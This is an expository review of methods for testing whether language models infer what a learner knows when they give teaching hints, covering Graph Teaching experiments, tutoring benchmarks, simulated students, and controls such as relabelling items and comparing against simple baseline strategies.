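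With too few items, the result depends on the quirks of particular graphs. Suppose a model's average score varies from graph to graph with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five graphs, a 95% confidence interval for its average over all graphs of that kind extends about 0.25 either way, compared with about 0.06 for 50 graphs. Running the model a thousand times on the same five graphs would not narrow the first interval, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of graphs. A tester can check whether the conclusion depends on any single graph by leaving out one at a time.

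### People teach differently after different graphs

Harootonian and colleagues used a simpler contrast than the full crossed design. The Reward Heuristic and the Bayes-Optimal Teacher choose the same edge on *congruent* items but different edges on *incongruent* items, where the Reward Heuristic's choice is much worse for the learner. The five-edge graph is congruent when E is worth 2 points. It is only mildly incongruent when E is worth 7, because the Reward Heuristic's hint still gets a Teaching Score of 0.78.

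The human study used these items in two pre-registered experiments, whose plans the researchers recorded in advance. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* reports that people in Experiment 2 used mentalizing or heuristics depending on the environment. Experiment 3 showed the same effect among participants who received no extra help. Those who had practised on congruent graphs relied more on the Reward Heuristic, and taught worse on later incongruent graphs, than those who had practised on incongruent ones.

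Nobody told the participants how their hints had turned out. Harootonian and colleagues had already found in 2024 that teaching strategies can change without explicit feedback. One plausible explanation is that people can see the conflict in an incongruent graph, because the richest edge is plainly no use to a learner who took this route. Congruent graphs have no such conflict, so people can stop thinking about the learner without doing worse. *Belief Neglect*, a preprint on social reasoning, describes a similar pattern outside teaching, in which people used someone else's beliefs only after training on a task that required it.

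In Experiment 3, some participants also did an exercise before each practice hint. They marked either three edges that the learner might not know ("inference scaffolding") or three edges connected to high-value circles ("reward scaffolding"). The other participants went straight to teaching. Marking what the learner might not know improved people's teaching, and the improvement lasted into the test, which didn't include the exercise. Marking high-value circles made people's choices more consistent with the Reward Heuristic and could lower their scores on incongruent graphs. Both exercises removed the difference between the two kinds of practice.

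The lasting improvement is some evidence that people were reasoning about the learner, but the exercise might instead have taught them a better rule, such as looking for valuable circles that the learner passed by.

### The same experiment on language models

In their 2026 study, Harootonian and colleagues repeated Experiment 3 with language models, testing every combination of the two kinds of practice and three kinds of prompt. Each of the six combinations had about 20 to 30 simulated teachers per model. "Training" here means earlier trials in the same conversation, which did not change the models' parameters.

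For each simulated teacher, the researchers picked five graphs from a pool of either ten congruent or ten incongruent ones. Over 15 training trials, the teacher saw the five graphs, then their mirror images, then the originals again. It then saw five incongruent test graphs with no marking exercise. Every teacher saw the same test graphs in the same order. As in the baseline experiment, the teacher received no feedback and its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. These answers now included the edges it had marked.

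The models did both marking exercises well, and under reward scaffolding they favoured the edges with the most points at their ends. But inference scaffolding did not reliably improve their teaching on the test graphs, and several models taught worse after scaffolding, especially the reward kind. In some models the problem appeared during training, when the hint came immediately after the marking, so it was not just a failure to carry a benefit over to the test. The difference between congruent and incongruent practice, which was clear in people, was inconsistent in the models.

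Harootonian and colleagues conclude that a language model can complete the exercise without using it to choose a hint, and that the exercise may work as just another instruction. They suggest that such prompts will help only if they are tightly coupled to the choice of hint. The distinction between information gain and utility offers a more specific reason why the exercise might not help. On the five-edge graph, a teacher completes the exercise perfectly by marking the three edges the learner may not know (A→D, S→B and B→E), but it still has to work out which one would help most. A tester could check whether this is the difficult step by adding a second exercise, in which the teacher estimates the learner's new score after each marked edge is given as a hint.

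A ceiling effect may also have hidden a benefit, because most of the models already taught well without help, whereas many people started with a heuristic and had more room to improve. A ceiling effect can't explain why some models got worse. One possible cause is the longer conversation, in which the model had repeatedly answered with three edges instead of one. The researchers' program took the last edge in each reply as the hint, so if a model listed three again, the program would have recorded an arbitrary one.

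The reward condition's printed instructions also include a flawed worked example. It gives the edges from 4 to 8, 2 to 5 and 0 to 3 as the best choices. These lead to 2, 4 and 3 points, although three other edges in the graph lead to 5 each. One of the inference scaffolding examples gives the same answer for the same graph and route. The models still mostly marked high-reward edges, so they seem to have followed the written instruction over the example. But the prompt did not consistently favour reward, which makes the declines after it harder to interpret.

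### What five incongruent graphs can show

The researchers also compared how well two strategies fitted the models' choices on the test graphs:

$$\Delta\text{BIC} = \text{BIC}_{\text{Reward Heuristic}} - \text{BIC}_{\text{Bayes-Optimal Teacher}}$$

The Bayes-Optimal Teacher fitted better than the heuristic across models and conditions. Reward scaffolding reduced this advantage for some models but did not produce the broad shift towards the heuristic seen in people.

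This is better evidence against the Reward Heuristic than the baseline experiment provided, because the rule does badly on every test graph. Even five choices can be decisive for a single run. With 17 edges to choose from, a teacher that always picked the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's edge could produce a difference of up to about 28 points, or odds of more than a million to one. The difference cannot be larger, because the Reward Heuristic can always be fitted with a $\beta$ of 0, which predicts random choice.

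Once the Reward Heuristic has fallen back on guessing, $\Delta$BIC measures only how closely the teacher's choices match the Bayes-Optimal Teacher's, so any rule that made the same choices on those five graphs, possibly including local repair, would receive the same score. Because all the test graphs were incongruent, the experiment also can't show how much a conflict with reward lowers a model's score. Measuring that would require congruent graphs of equal difficulty, so that a tester could compare the model's scores on the two kinds.

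Five graphs are too few for conclusions about incongruent graphs in general. One unusual graph accounts for a fifth of every score, and the 20 to 30 runs per condition repeat the same five problems. The experiment supports only the conclusion that the tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, were mostly not choosing the richest edge on these graphs. A crossed set of 50 or more graphs would let a tester estimate the three weights for each model, and running it would cost little.

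### Showing and doing

In Graph Teaching, the points go to the learner, and the teacher loses nothing by giving a hint. A test can also separate reward from information by making the teacher give up reward to be informative. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) does this and compares people who perform a task for its reward with people who perform it to teach an observer.

Suppose a player crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points, and each step takes away 1 point. A white path takes four steps and earns 6 points. A blue path takes five steps and earns 5 points if blue tiles are safe, but only 1 if they are dangerous. The player knows that blue is safe, but someone watching thinks that safe and dangerous are equally likely. A player who only wants points should take the white path, but the observer would learn little from that choice because white is better whether or not blue is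 safe. Taking the blue path earns one point less but is strong evidence that blue is safe.

The paper's model of showing builds on the observer's inference. If $j$ is a path and $r$ is the true state of the tiles, then

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid r) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(r \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The right side is the observer's belief in the truth after seeing the path, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours informative paths. In the example, a player who is just doing the task and follows the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$ takes the blue path 27% of the time. An observer who assumes this becomes 98% sure that blue is safe after seeing the blue path, but only 42% sure after seeing the white one. With $\alpha = 1$, a player who is showing therefore takes the blue path 70% of the time.

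In two experiments, people changed their behaviour as the model predicts when researchers asked them to demonstrate a task rather than just do it. Standard algorithms that infer an agent's goals from its actions also learned more from the demonstrations than from people simply doing the task.

A tester could give a language model the same grid under both instructions. A model that chooses only by reward would take the white path each time, so the change between the two conditions measures how readily the model gives up points to inform the observer. A shortcut such as "when asked to demonstrate, take the more colourful path" could also produce the change. To check for this, the tester can add a third condition in which the observer already knows that blue is safe. The observer would then learn nothing from the detour, so a model that still takes it is not basing its choice on what the observer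 knows.

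## Change the learner and see whether the teaching changes

A teacher that models its learner should give different advice when the learner changes, even if the problem stays the same. The easiest way to check is to edit the teacher's information about the learner, leave the rest of the prompt alone and measure how much the advice changes.

### Take away information about the student

*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) ran this test on 75 short scenarios from Lynnette, a tutoring program for solving equations. Ten children had used the program with a parent's help, and the language model had to suggest what the parent could say next. Besides the equation and the conversation so far, the prompt could include five kinds of information from Lynnette: the student's correct steps, the student's mistakes, a suggested next step, the skills involved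 and any hints already on the screen. The researchers made five copies of each scenario and removed a different kind of information from each. Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4o each responded to the original scenarios and all the copies, producing 1,350 replies in total.

The researchers turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model and each kind of information, they measured the average distance between the reply to the full prompt and the reply to the shortened one. They shuffled all 150 replies into random pairs 1,000 times to see what distances chance would produce. Of the 15 comparisons, only Llama3-70B's replies with and without the student's mistakes differed significantly (p = 0.035).

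Borchers and Shou conclude that the models adapted very little, but their baseline makes adaptation hard to detect. They compare against random pairs of replies, which are usually about two different equations. Two replies about the same equation therefore counted as a change only if they differed more than replies about different equations normally do. In 12 of the 15 comparisons they differed less, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that the advice stayed the same. It would be fairer to give the model the same full prompt twice and check whether removing information changes the reply more than repeating the prompt does.

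Even with a better baseline, a changed reply is necessary but not sufficient to show that the teacher models the learner. If a student's mistakes never affect the advice on items where they should, the teacher isn't using those mistakes. But a reply can change because the prompt got shorter, or because the teacher follows a rule such as "if the prompt lists a mistake, correct it", which responds to every mistake without estimating what the student knows.

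Swapping information about the learner shows more than removing it, because the tester can predict how the advice should change. For the equation 3(x + 2) = 15, the tester could give the teacher the work of the student who couldn't expand the bracket, then the work of the student who made the subtraction error. Judges who haven't seen the prompts would then try to match each reply to the right student. If they can't, the teacher may be changing its wording without adapting its advice to the student.

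Sometimes the best advice doesn't depend on the student's work. Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026), in *AdaTutor*, trained four versions of a tutor on different amounts of the dialogue and tested them on simulated students. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, students reached the right answer 72.7% of the time with the tutor given the whole dialogue and 50.6% with the tutor given none of it. A tutor given only the student's latest reply did about as well as the one given everything, at 72.4%. But on the multiple-choice questions of ScienceQA, the tutor given no dialogue did slightly better than the one given all of it (66.7% against 63.9%). A tutor that ignores the student does no worse on questions like these, so a tester should choose items on which the information is known to help.

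Adak and colleagues counted 14 tutoring studies in which an estimate of the student's state influenced a later action. They warn that building such a connection does not prove that it works, and they ask developers to show that changing the estimate changes the intervention. Few developers can assume the estimate is right, either. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a widely used language model with deep knowledge tracing, a neural network trained on records of students' answers to predict whether the next answer will be correct. The neural network scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The language model scored about 6% lower even after extra training on the task, and some of its estimates of students' mastery moved smoothly in the wrong direction.

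### A learner who does not plan ahead

One test edits the learner's record to change what they seem to know. A harder test changes the learner policy, the rule that turns knowledge into actions, so that the same behaviour has a different explanation.

In the five-edge graph with E worth 7 points, A→D is the best hint for a learner who plans its route and goes S→A→C. Suppose instead that the learner is greedy. At every circle it takes the known edge that leads to the largest next reward, without looking further ahead, and stops if it knows no way onward.

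A greedy learner that went S→A→C cannot know S→B, because B is worth 2 points and A only 1. It cannot know A→D either, because D is worth more than C. The route gives no information about B→E, since the learner never reached B, so with a flat prior there is a 50% chance that it knows this edge.

If the teacher reveals S→B, the learner will go to B. It then either continues to E for a total of 9 points or, if it doesn't know B→E, stops at B with 2 points, the same total as before. Revealing A→D still raises the total from 2 to 5. Revealing B→E achieves nothing, because the learner will still go to A. The utilities are therefore:

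$$U(S{\to}B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 7 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = 3.5, \qquad U(A{\to}D) = 3, \qquad U(B{\to}E) = 0$$

The best hint is now S→B, although the graph, the points and the route are unchanged. Any rule that uses only these three things gives both learners the same hint, so it must be wrong for one of them. The local repair rule reveals A→D to both, and the Reward Heuristic reveals B→E to both. The Q-value model, which ignores the learner, reveals S→B to both, so it gives the greedy learner the best hint by accident. A tester should therefore give credit only when the teacher chooses the best hint for both learners.

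An average Teaching Score could easily hide a failure here. A teacher that still assumes the learner is a planner will reveal A→D to the greedy learner and score 0.86 (3 divided by 3.5). The teacher's pattern of choices is more informative. With $\beta$ at 1, an ideal teacher reveals B→E 24% of the time to a planner but less than 2% of the time to a greedy learner, and reveals S→B 24% of the time to a planner but 59% of the time to a greedy learner.

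A hint can also harm a greedy learner. A planner can ignore a new edge that doesn't improve its route, so no hint can lower its score. But if C were worth 3 points instead of 1, a greedy learner who followed S→B and got stuck at B would lose 2 points. Items like this would expose a teacher that treats any new information as harmless.

### More learners on the same graph

Other learner policies lead to different patterns of advice. The table compares five learners that all went S→A→C. The half-random learner takes its best route half the time and otherwise picks at random from the complete routes it knows. The misinformed learner plans well but wrongly believes that D is worth nothing. The last learner cares only about reaching D, and the teacher's job is to help it do so.

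| Learner | E = 5 | E = 7 | E = 8 | E = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A→D | A→D | A→D | S→B or B→E |
| Greedy | A→D | S→B | S→B | S→B |
| Half-random | A→D | A→D | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Misinformed about D | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Wants only to reach D | A→D | A→D | A→D | A→D |

Each row is different, so a teacher's hints across the four values of E can show which kind of learner it is assuming. The best hint changes when E is worth 9 for the planner, 7.8 for the half-random learner and 6 for the greedy one. The half-random learner is the hardest to distinguish, because at E = 8 its best hint is barely better than A→D. This learner might have chosen its route at random, so the route makes it only 78% likely, rather than certain, that the learner lacks A→D.

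The misinformed learner has a false belief, which learners in the original task never have. It may already know the edge A→D but see no reason to use it, and telling it about the edge won't help while it thinks D is worthless.

A tester can describe the new learner to the teacher or let the teacher work it out from examples. To describe the learner, the tester has to rewrite the instructions. In the April 2026 study, Harootonian and colleagues told the models, "you assume they took the best path available to them". Two other sentences in the prompt make the same point, and all three would have to change.

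The worked examples in the prompt also need checking, because one of them would contradict a description of a greedy learner. Its recommended answer is to reveal either the edge from circle 3 to circle 5 or the edge from 5 to 8. For a greedy learner on that graph, revealing the first edge is as likely to lose a point as to gain one, and revealing the second is useless because the learner never gets to circle 5.

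The test is harder when the teacher sees examples of the learner's choices without a description of its policy, because the teacher must infer the policy before using it. Suppose D is worth 10 points and the learner knows all five edges, but goes S→B→E for 9 points instead of S→A→D for 11. A planner would never do this, and a half-random learner would do it one time in six, so three such trips in a row are good evidence that the learner is greedy. Leaving out the description also prevents the teacher from reacting to the word "greedy".

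Greedy behaviour is common in textbooks and computer science, so language models were probably trained on many descriptions of it. A more unusual policy, such as always taking the second-largest next reward, would be further from their training data. Harootonian and colleagues did not test any unfamiliar policy.

### Do language models expect people to be rational?

AI teachers may have trouble with learners who don't plan well, because language models can overestimate how rationally people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared language models' predictions of people's choices between gambles with real choices on 9,831 problems. A perfectly rational player would always take the gamble with the higher expected value, or average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this rational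 choice at 0.94, while people's actual choices correlated with it at 0.48.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 choices someone had made between sets of sweets, and judged how strongly each one showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People also interpret the behaviour of others as if it were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. A model that shares this assumption will therefore explain behaviour much as people do, but predict it poorly.

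In Graph Teaching, the assumption that the learner plans well is correct, and the instructions include it. A teacher could therefore fit the Bayes-Optimal Teacher well by always assuming good planning, without modeling how this particular learner chooses. Testing the teacher with the greedy and half-random learners would show whether it can drop the assumption.

Some evidence suggests that describing the learner can help. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people actually chose. So the model could predict less rational behaviour, but didn't do so when predicting people's choices.

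These experiments used models from 2024. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick). In the game they played, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the others pick at random, 33 is a good choice. If the others have worked this out too, 22 is better, and with enough steps of this reasoning the answer falls to 0. The models adjusted to descriptions of their opponents but treated them as more sophisticated than human players do.

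The game is famous, so the models may partly have been recalling the textbook solution. Alekseenko and colleagues also note that the tendency isn't universal, citing other researchers who found language models less sophisticated than people in a different game that involves requesting money. Models from late 2026 could behave differently in either game.

Human teachers are an imperfect standard here. *When teaching breaks down* describes a simple task in which adults failed to teach beginners but were confident that they had succeeded. The teachers chose good examples, judged against a formal model of a rational teacher, but they misjudged the learners, who found some wrong hypotheses plausible that the teachers never addressed. When the researchers limited the hypotheses learners could consider, the learners did better.

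An AI teacher could make the same mistake and still match human teachers closely. A tester should therefore compute the right hint from the learner's actual policy, as in the table, and assess agreement with people separately.

### Teaching students of unknown types

*Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) presents ADAPT, the fullest published test with several kinds of student. The teacher knows which kinds of student exist but not which kind it is teaching. In each round, it picks a question, sees the student's answer and then reveals the correct one. The teacher aims to make the student believe the right rule as soon as possible.

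ADAPT has three subjects. In fractions, one type of student treats multiplication like addition and thinks that 1/5 × 2/5 is 2/5, while the other treats addition like multiplication and thinks that 1/2 + 1/4 is 2/6. In English verbs, there are four types of student, each unfamiliar with a different past-tense ending, such as the "-ied" in "fried". The third subject is a mystery function called "wug", which computes $ax + b$ for some numbers and is undefined for others. One type of student is wrong about where the function is undefined, and the other is wrong about the value of $b$.

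The simulated students are programs that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They differ in their priors, so the same example can teach one type a great deal and another almost nothing. If the correct condition is "greater than 2" and a student believes it is "greater than 4", only the inputs 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake, because the student already expects the correct answer for every other input.

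Ross and Andreas also built a teacher for this task, called AToM, which works in two steps. First it finds the student type $\alpha$ that best explains the student's answers so far:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\max_{\alpha} \sum_i \log p_S(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \text{earlier examples}, \alpha)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the student's answer to question $x_i$, and $p_S$ is the probability that a student of type $\alpha$ would give it. AToM then picks the next example $(x, y)$ to make the student believe the correct rule $h^*$ as strongly as possible:

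$$\arg\max_{x,\,y}\; p_S(h^* \mid \text{earlier examples}, x, y, \hat{\alpha})$$

AToM infers the student's type by inverse planning and then chooses what to teach, much like the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, but it commits to the most likely type instead of averaging over all of them. It also doesn't ask questions just to find out a student's type.

Of the simpler teachers in the comparison, one picks examples at random, and another ranks them once at the start and works down the list. The "non-adaptive" teacher chooses examples as carefully as AToM but guesses the student's type at the start and never revises the guess. Ross and Andreas also gave the true type to GPT-4 and to versions of these teachers, except the random one, to see how well each could do without having to infer it.

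AToM taught almost as well as the best teacher that knew the true type, so the students' answers contain enough information to identify their type. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 beat random examples but did worse than AToM and the non-adaptive teacher. It still fell short when given the student's type, so part of its problem was choosing examples. Its overall score therefore can't be used to measure how well it understood the student.

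For a more direct measure, the researchers asked GPT-4 at the end of each session what type of student it had been teaching. It was right every time for verbs, 66.67% of the time for fractions and 53.47% of the time for functions. Fractions and functions each had two types of student, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A tester who questions the teacher only at the end may miss an estimate that it had earlier, when the estimate was useful. For functions, GPT-4's accuracy was 64.2% after 10 steps and then fell steadily until step 40. By then, most students had learned the rule, and Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 gave too much weight to their recent correct answers. GPT-4's choices also showed some adaptation, because examples that could correct a student's mistake came earlier than they would have from a random teacher.

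The human part of the study used only the mystery function. A misleading hint gave each participant one of the two wrong beliefs, and the participant then spent ten minutes with GPT-4, AToM or a random teacher. GPT-4 and AToM taught about equally well, and both did significantly better than the random teacher. But AToM identified the participant's type 71.33% of the time, compared with only 52.61% for GPT-4.

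GPT-4 thus taught people as well as AToM while doing little better than chance at identifying what they had misunderstood. One possible reason is that it tended to start with inputs close to zero, which may make it easier for people to work out a formula. Starting with such inputs is a good rule for teaching almost anyone and requires no model of the individual.

Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4, but their results on ADAPT don't seem to have been published. Testing them would be fairly easy because the code is public and the students are programs.

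### Types that call for different teaching

This test works only if different types of student benefit from different teaching. AdaTutor chooses among six teaching strategies, such as giving a hint, explaining a rule or working through a similar problem as an example. Ambati and colleagues tested it on students with gaps in their knowledge, students with misconceptions and students with both. On GSM8K, worked examples were the best single strategy for all three types. A tutor that knew each student's type and used the best strategy for that type would have corrected 64.9% of the initially wrong answers, the same share as a tutor that gave everyone worked examples.

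AdaTutor corrected 71.4%, so it gained from something other than matching a strategy to a type. It often changed strategy during a conversation, and it also wrote better feedback. The tie is the important result for a tester, because it means these three types can't distinguish a tutor that identifies its students from one that treats them all alike. A tester can check for this problem before running any language model by finding the best fixed treatment for each type and confirming that these treatments differ.

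### Training a model to infer preferences

If language models are poor at learning about individuals, training may help. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes experiments at Google in which language models recommended flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, predicted which one the user would choose and then saw the user's actual choice. A Bayesian assistant, which updated its estimate of the user's preferences after every round, was right 81% of the time by the end. Untrained language models did much worse and often stopped improving after the first round. Some used heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

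The researchers then trained Gemma and Qwen models to imitate either an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user went on to choose, or the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. The second method worked better. The researchers' explanation is that imitating sensible guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to update. Models trained this way agreed with the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time.

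The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which were not part of the training. This counts against the models having merely memorized which flight to recommend in which situation. But a learned mapping from choices to preferences could transfer the same way, since all three tasks involve learning what someone likes from what they pick. Using such a mapping would be amortized inference, and it could still include an estimate of the user.

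A stronger test would change how the users choose. For example, users might take the first acceptable flight on the list instead of comparing all three. A model that has learned only to treat choices as preferences would infer that these users like whatever is listed first. For the same reason, a tester should find out whether developers have trained a teacher on Bayesian answers, and keep the choice policies used in the test out of that training.

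### Why programmed learners are safer

Many developers now test tutors on other language models that play students. This is cheap and allows natural conversation, but the simulated student may not have the difficulty the tutor is supposed to find.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with three kinds of feedback. Suppose a student calculates 82 − 25 = 63 by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. Targeted feedback explains borrowing, misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception, and generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong. A student who really has the misconception should switch to the right answer much more often after targeted feedback. The researchers' Selective Flip Score measures this:

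$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

$F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 0 means the content of the feedback makes no difference.

All seven language models that Do and colleagues tested scored close to 0. As a student, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 91% of its arithmetic answers after targeted feedback, 89% after misaligned feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B scored 0.01 because it corrected more than 90% whichever type of feedback it received. Prompting the models to consider whether the feedback applied to their own reasoning helped only a little. The models apparently took any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly.

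With a student like this, a tutor that diagnoses the wrong misconception looks almost as effective as one that gets it right. The test would then reward fluent feedback whether or not the tutor models the student.

The result needs some qualification because the prompt gave the simulated student its wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer the misconception before it could act on it. Also, a real student who hears only that 63 is wrong will sometimes find the mistake, so a realistic score would be below 1. Training models on examples of students who changed their minds only for the right reason raised the score by as much as 0.56.

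Comparisons with real students point to further problems with simulated ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 conversations between students and human tutors to check how well language models reproduce what students say, the errors they make and how they learn. They warn that without first checking the simulated students, it is hard to know whether a system built with them is reliable. Adak and colleagues add that simulated students can leak answers or pretend to be confused, which makes a tutor look better than it is.

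Yuan, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) that the validity of a simulated student depends on specifying what it knows and how it learns. A programmed learner meets this requirement automatically. The learner in Graph Teaching can't solve the problem with knowledge it isn't supposed to have, and the tester can calculate the best hint exactly. However, the learner can't ask a question or explain what confuses it.

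AdaTutor's simulated students are a compromise for tests that need conversation. A separate record lists which concepts the student has mastered, lacks or misunderstands. After each piece of feedback, one language model call determines whether the record should change, and a second writes the student's reply from the updated record. Because both steps still depend on a language model, Ambati and colleagues tested every misconception before using it, and kept it only if the simulated student followed the mistaken belief and did worse than one who had mastered the same concept.

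## Rule out other reasons for passing or failing

A tester could misread a teacher's score on any of these tests by crediting the teacher with a learner model it doesn't have, or by missing one it does have. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes a story test that could lead to both mistakes. In each story, a character makes a hurtful remark without knowing some important fact. GPT-4 failed when researchers asked whether the speaker knew the fact, but passed when they asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. It had apparently made the right inference but wouldn't commit to it without near certainty. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard test, but only because it generally answered that speakers didn't know, even when their remarks implied that they did.

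### Passing without a learner model

A model may pass because its training data included the test items or close variants of them. The stimulus files for Graph Teaching include the ideal teacher's value for every edge. If a newer model was trained on those files, it could give the best hint for all 20 graphs from memory.

Writing new items helps, but only if their structure is new too. Keller and Eisenmann report that Kosinski's research assistant wrote 40 new false-belief stories without knowing the hypothesis. A model can't have memorized their answers, but it may still have learned the pattern. Lin reports that GPT-4's accuracy on one set of altered stories fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it.

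When a teaching task uses graphs, a tester can compare three versions of it. The first uses the original graphs. The second uses the same graphs with the circles renamed, the edge list shuffled and all the points multiplied by 3, none of which changes the best hint. The third uses newly generated graphs on which the best hint beats the second-best by a similar margin. A drop in performance from the original to the relabelled graphs suggests that the teacher remembered the items or relied on the numbering. A further drop on the new graphs suggests that it knew the old structures.

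Relabelling also removes associations with particular words. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, because language models favour some of the usual names.

Instructions can give the teacher part of the inference. The Graph Teaching prompt tells the teacher to assume that the learner took the best path available. It also explains that the learner in the example earned only 4 points because it was "unaware of a better route". The extra instructions for inference scaffolding add that a learner who had known about certain edges would have taken them, so the teacher can be confident that the learner doesn't know them. This is inverse planning stated as a rule, and a teacher could apply it without having thought of it.

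A better control than deleting these sentences is to state the learner's policy without its consequences: "The student takes the route worth the most points among those it knows." A teacher who doesn't know how the learner chooses can't infer anything from its route. The tester can then compare this version with a paraphrase and with a version that also explains the consequences. If good hints appear only with the explanation, the teacher is probably following an instruction. If the paraphrase alone changes the hints, the results depend too much on wording to support either conclusion.

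The worked examples in the prompt need a similar check because they fit both the Reward Heuristic and the local repair rule. A tester can run the task with no examples, with the original examples, and with examples on which both rules fail, such as the seven-edge graph when the learner goes S→A→C. A teacher that copies a rule from its examples should do worse when the examples no longer fit that rule.

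False credit can also come from underestimating how well a simple strategy does. On the five-edge graph with E worth 7 points, a teacher that picks edges at random gets an average Teaching Score of 0.51. A teacher that avoids the two edges the learner has just used, and otherwise picks at random, gets 0.85. That is more than the Reward Heuristic's 0.78, and it takes no thought about what the learner is missing. Harootonian and colleagues plot the scores of their formal strategies beside those of the language models, which is a better comparison than chance. But a tester should also run simple rules that nobody would propose as a theory of teaching, and measure scores from the best of them:

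$$\text{Adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{best simple strategy}}{1 - \text{best simple strategy}}$$

By this measure, a Teaching Score of 0.90 on the five-edge graph is only a third of the way from the avoidance rule's score to a perfect score.

### Questions that locate a failure

A teacher with a good learner model can still give a bad hint because it misread the list of edges, added up the points incorrectly or misunderstood how the learner chooses. A tester can find out where it went wrong by asking about each step separately. The questions below use the five-edge graph, where A is worth 1 point, B 2, C 1, D 4 and E 7.

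| Step | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the graph | Where can you go from A in one step, and what is each circle worth? | C (1 point) and D (4 points) |
| Plan a learner's route | A learner knows S→A, A→C, S→B and B→E. Which way does it go? | S→B→E, for 9 points |
| Predict the next move | A learner went S→A→C. D is now worth 10 points. Which way does it go next time? | S→A→C again |
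| Say what it doesn't know | Which edge does this learner certainly lack, and which might it lack? | Certainly A→D, and at least one of S→B and B→E |
| Compare the gains | With D back at 4, what would it gain from A→D? From S→B, if it knows B→E? | 3 points; 7 points |
| Teach | Which edge should you reveal? | A→D |

If the teacher can't read the graph, its hints are not evidence about its learner model, and the tester should try another format, such as a separate line for each circle. A teacher that can plan a route but sends the learner to D in the third question has ignored what this learner knows. A teacher that makes mistakes only when comparing gains may have a good learner model but be bad at choosing between hints.

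Small errors also add up. If a teacher gets each of the first five steps right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. A tester who saw only the final hints might conclude that the teacher models some learners and not others.

Each question should go in a fresh conversation, because asking what the learner doesn't know may prompt an inference the teacher would not otherwise have made. All the questions should also concern the same graph. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) tested small models from 2023 and 2024 on plain facts about a story and on what an unaware character would do next, but it used different stories for the two tests. The version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions gave the right answer to factual questions an average probability of 0.85, up from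 0.56 for the original version. On one set of predictions about unaware characters, the probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Better reading did not bring better predictions on that set, but because the stories differed, the experiment can't show whether the model had understood the ones on which it failed.

### Knowing what a learner lacks and acting on it

A model can also answer the question about the learner's knowledge correctly and then fail to use the answer. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) calls recognizing a mental state *explicit* theory of mind, and using it to predict or judge behaviour *applied* theory of mind. The study measured the gap between the two in Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss-20B, using four existing sets of questions.

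The clearest results come from SimpleToM, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The model has to judge whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, predict what she will do next, and judge whether it would be reasonable for her to pay. Each question has two possible answers.

Llama answered 99.4% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour and 26.2% about reasonableness. Its overall accuracy of 51.5% looks like guessing, but the two scores well below 50% show that it usually expected characters to act on information they didn't have.

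The researchers then tried several kinds of help. Putting the model's own answer about awareness into the prompt as a reminder raised Llama's score on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. When they also briefly trained a small set of added parameters on an answered question, the score rose to 69.7%. Larger models can have this gap too. In the original SimpleToM study, a reminder raised GPT-4o's score on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%.

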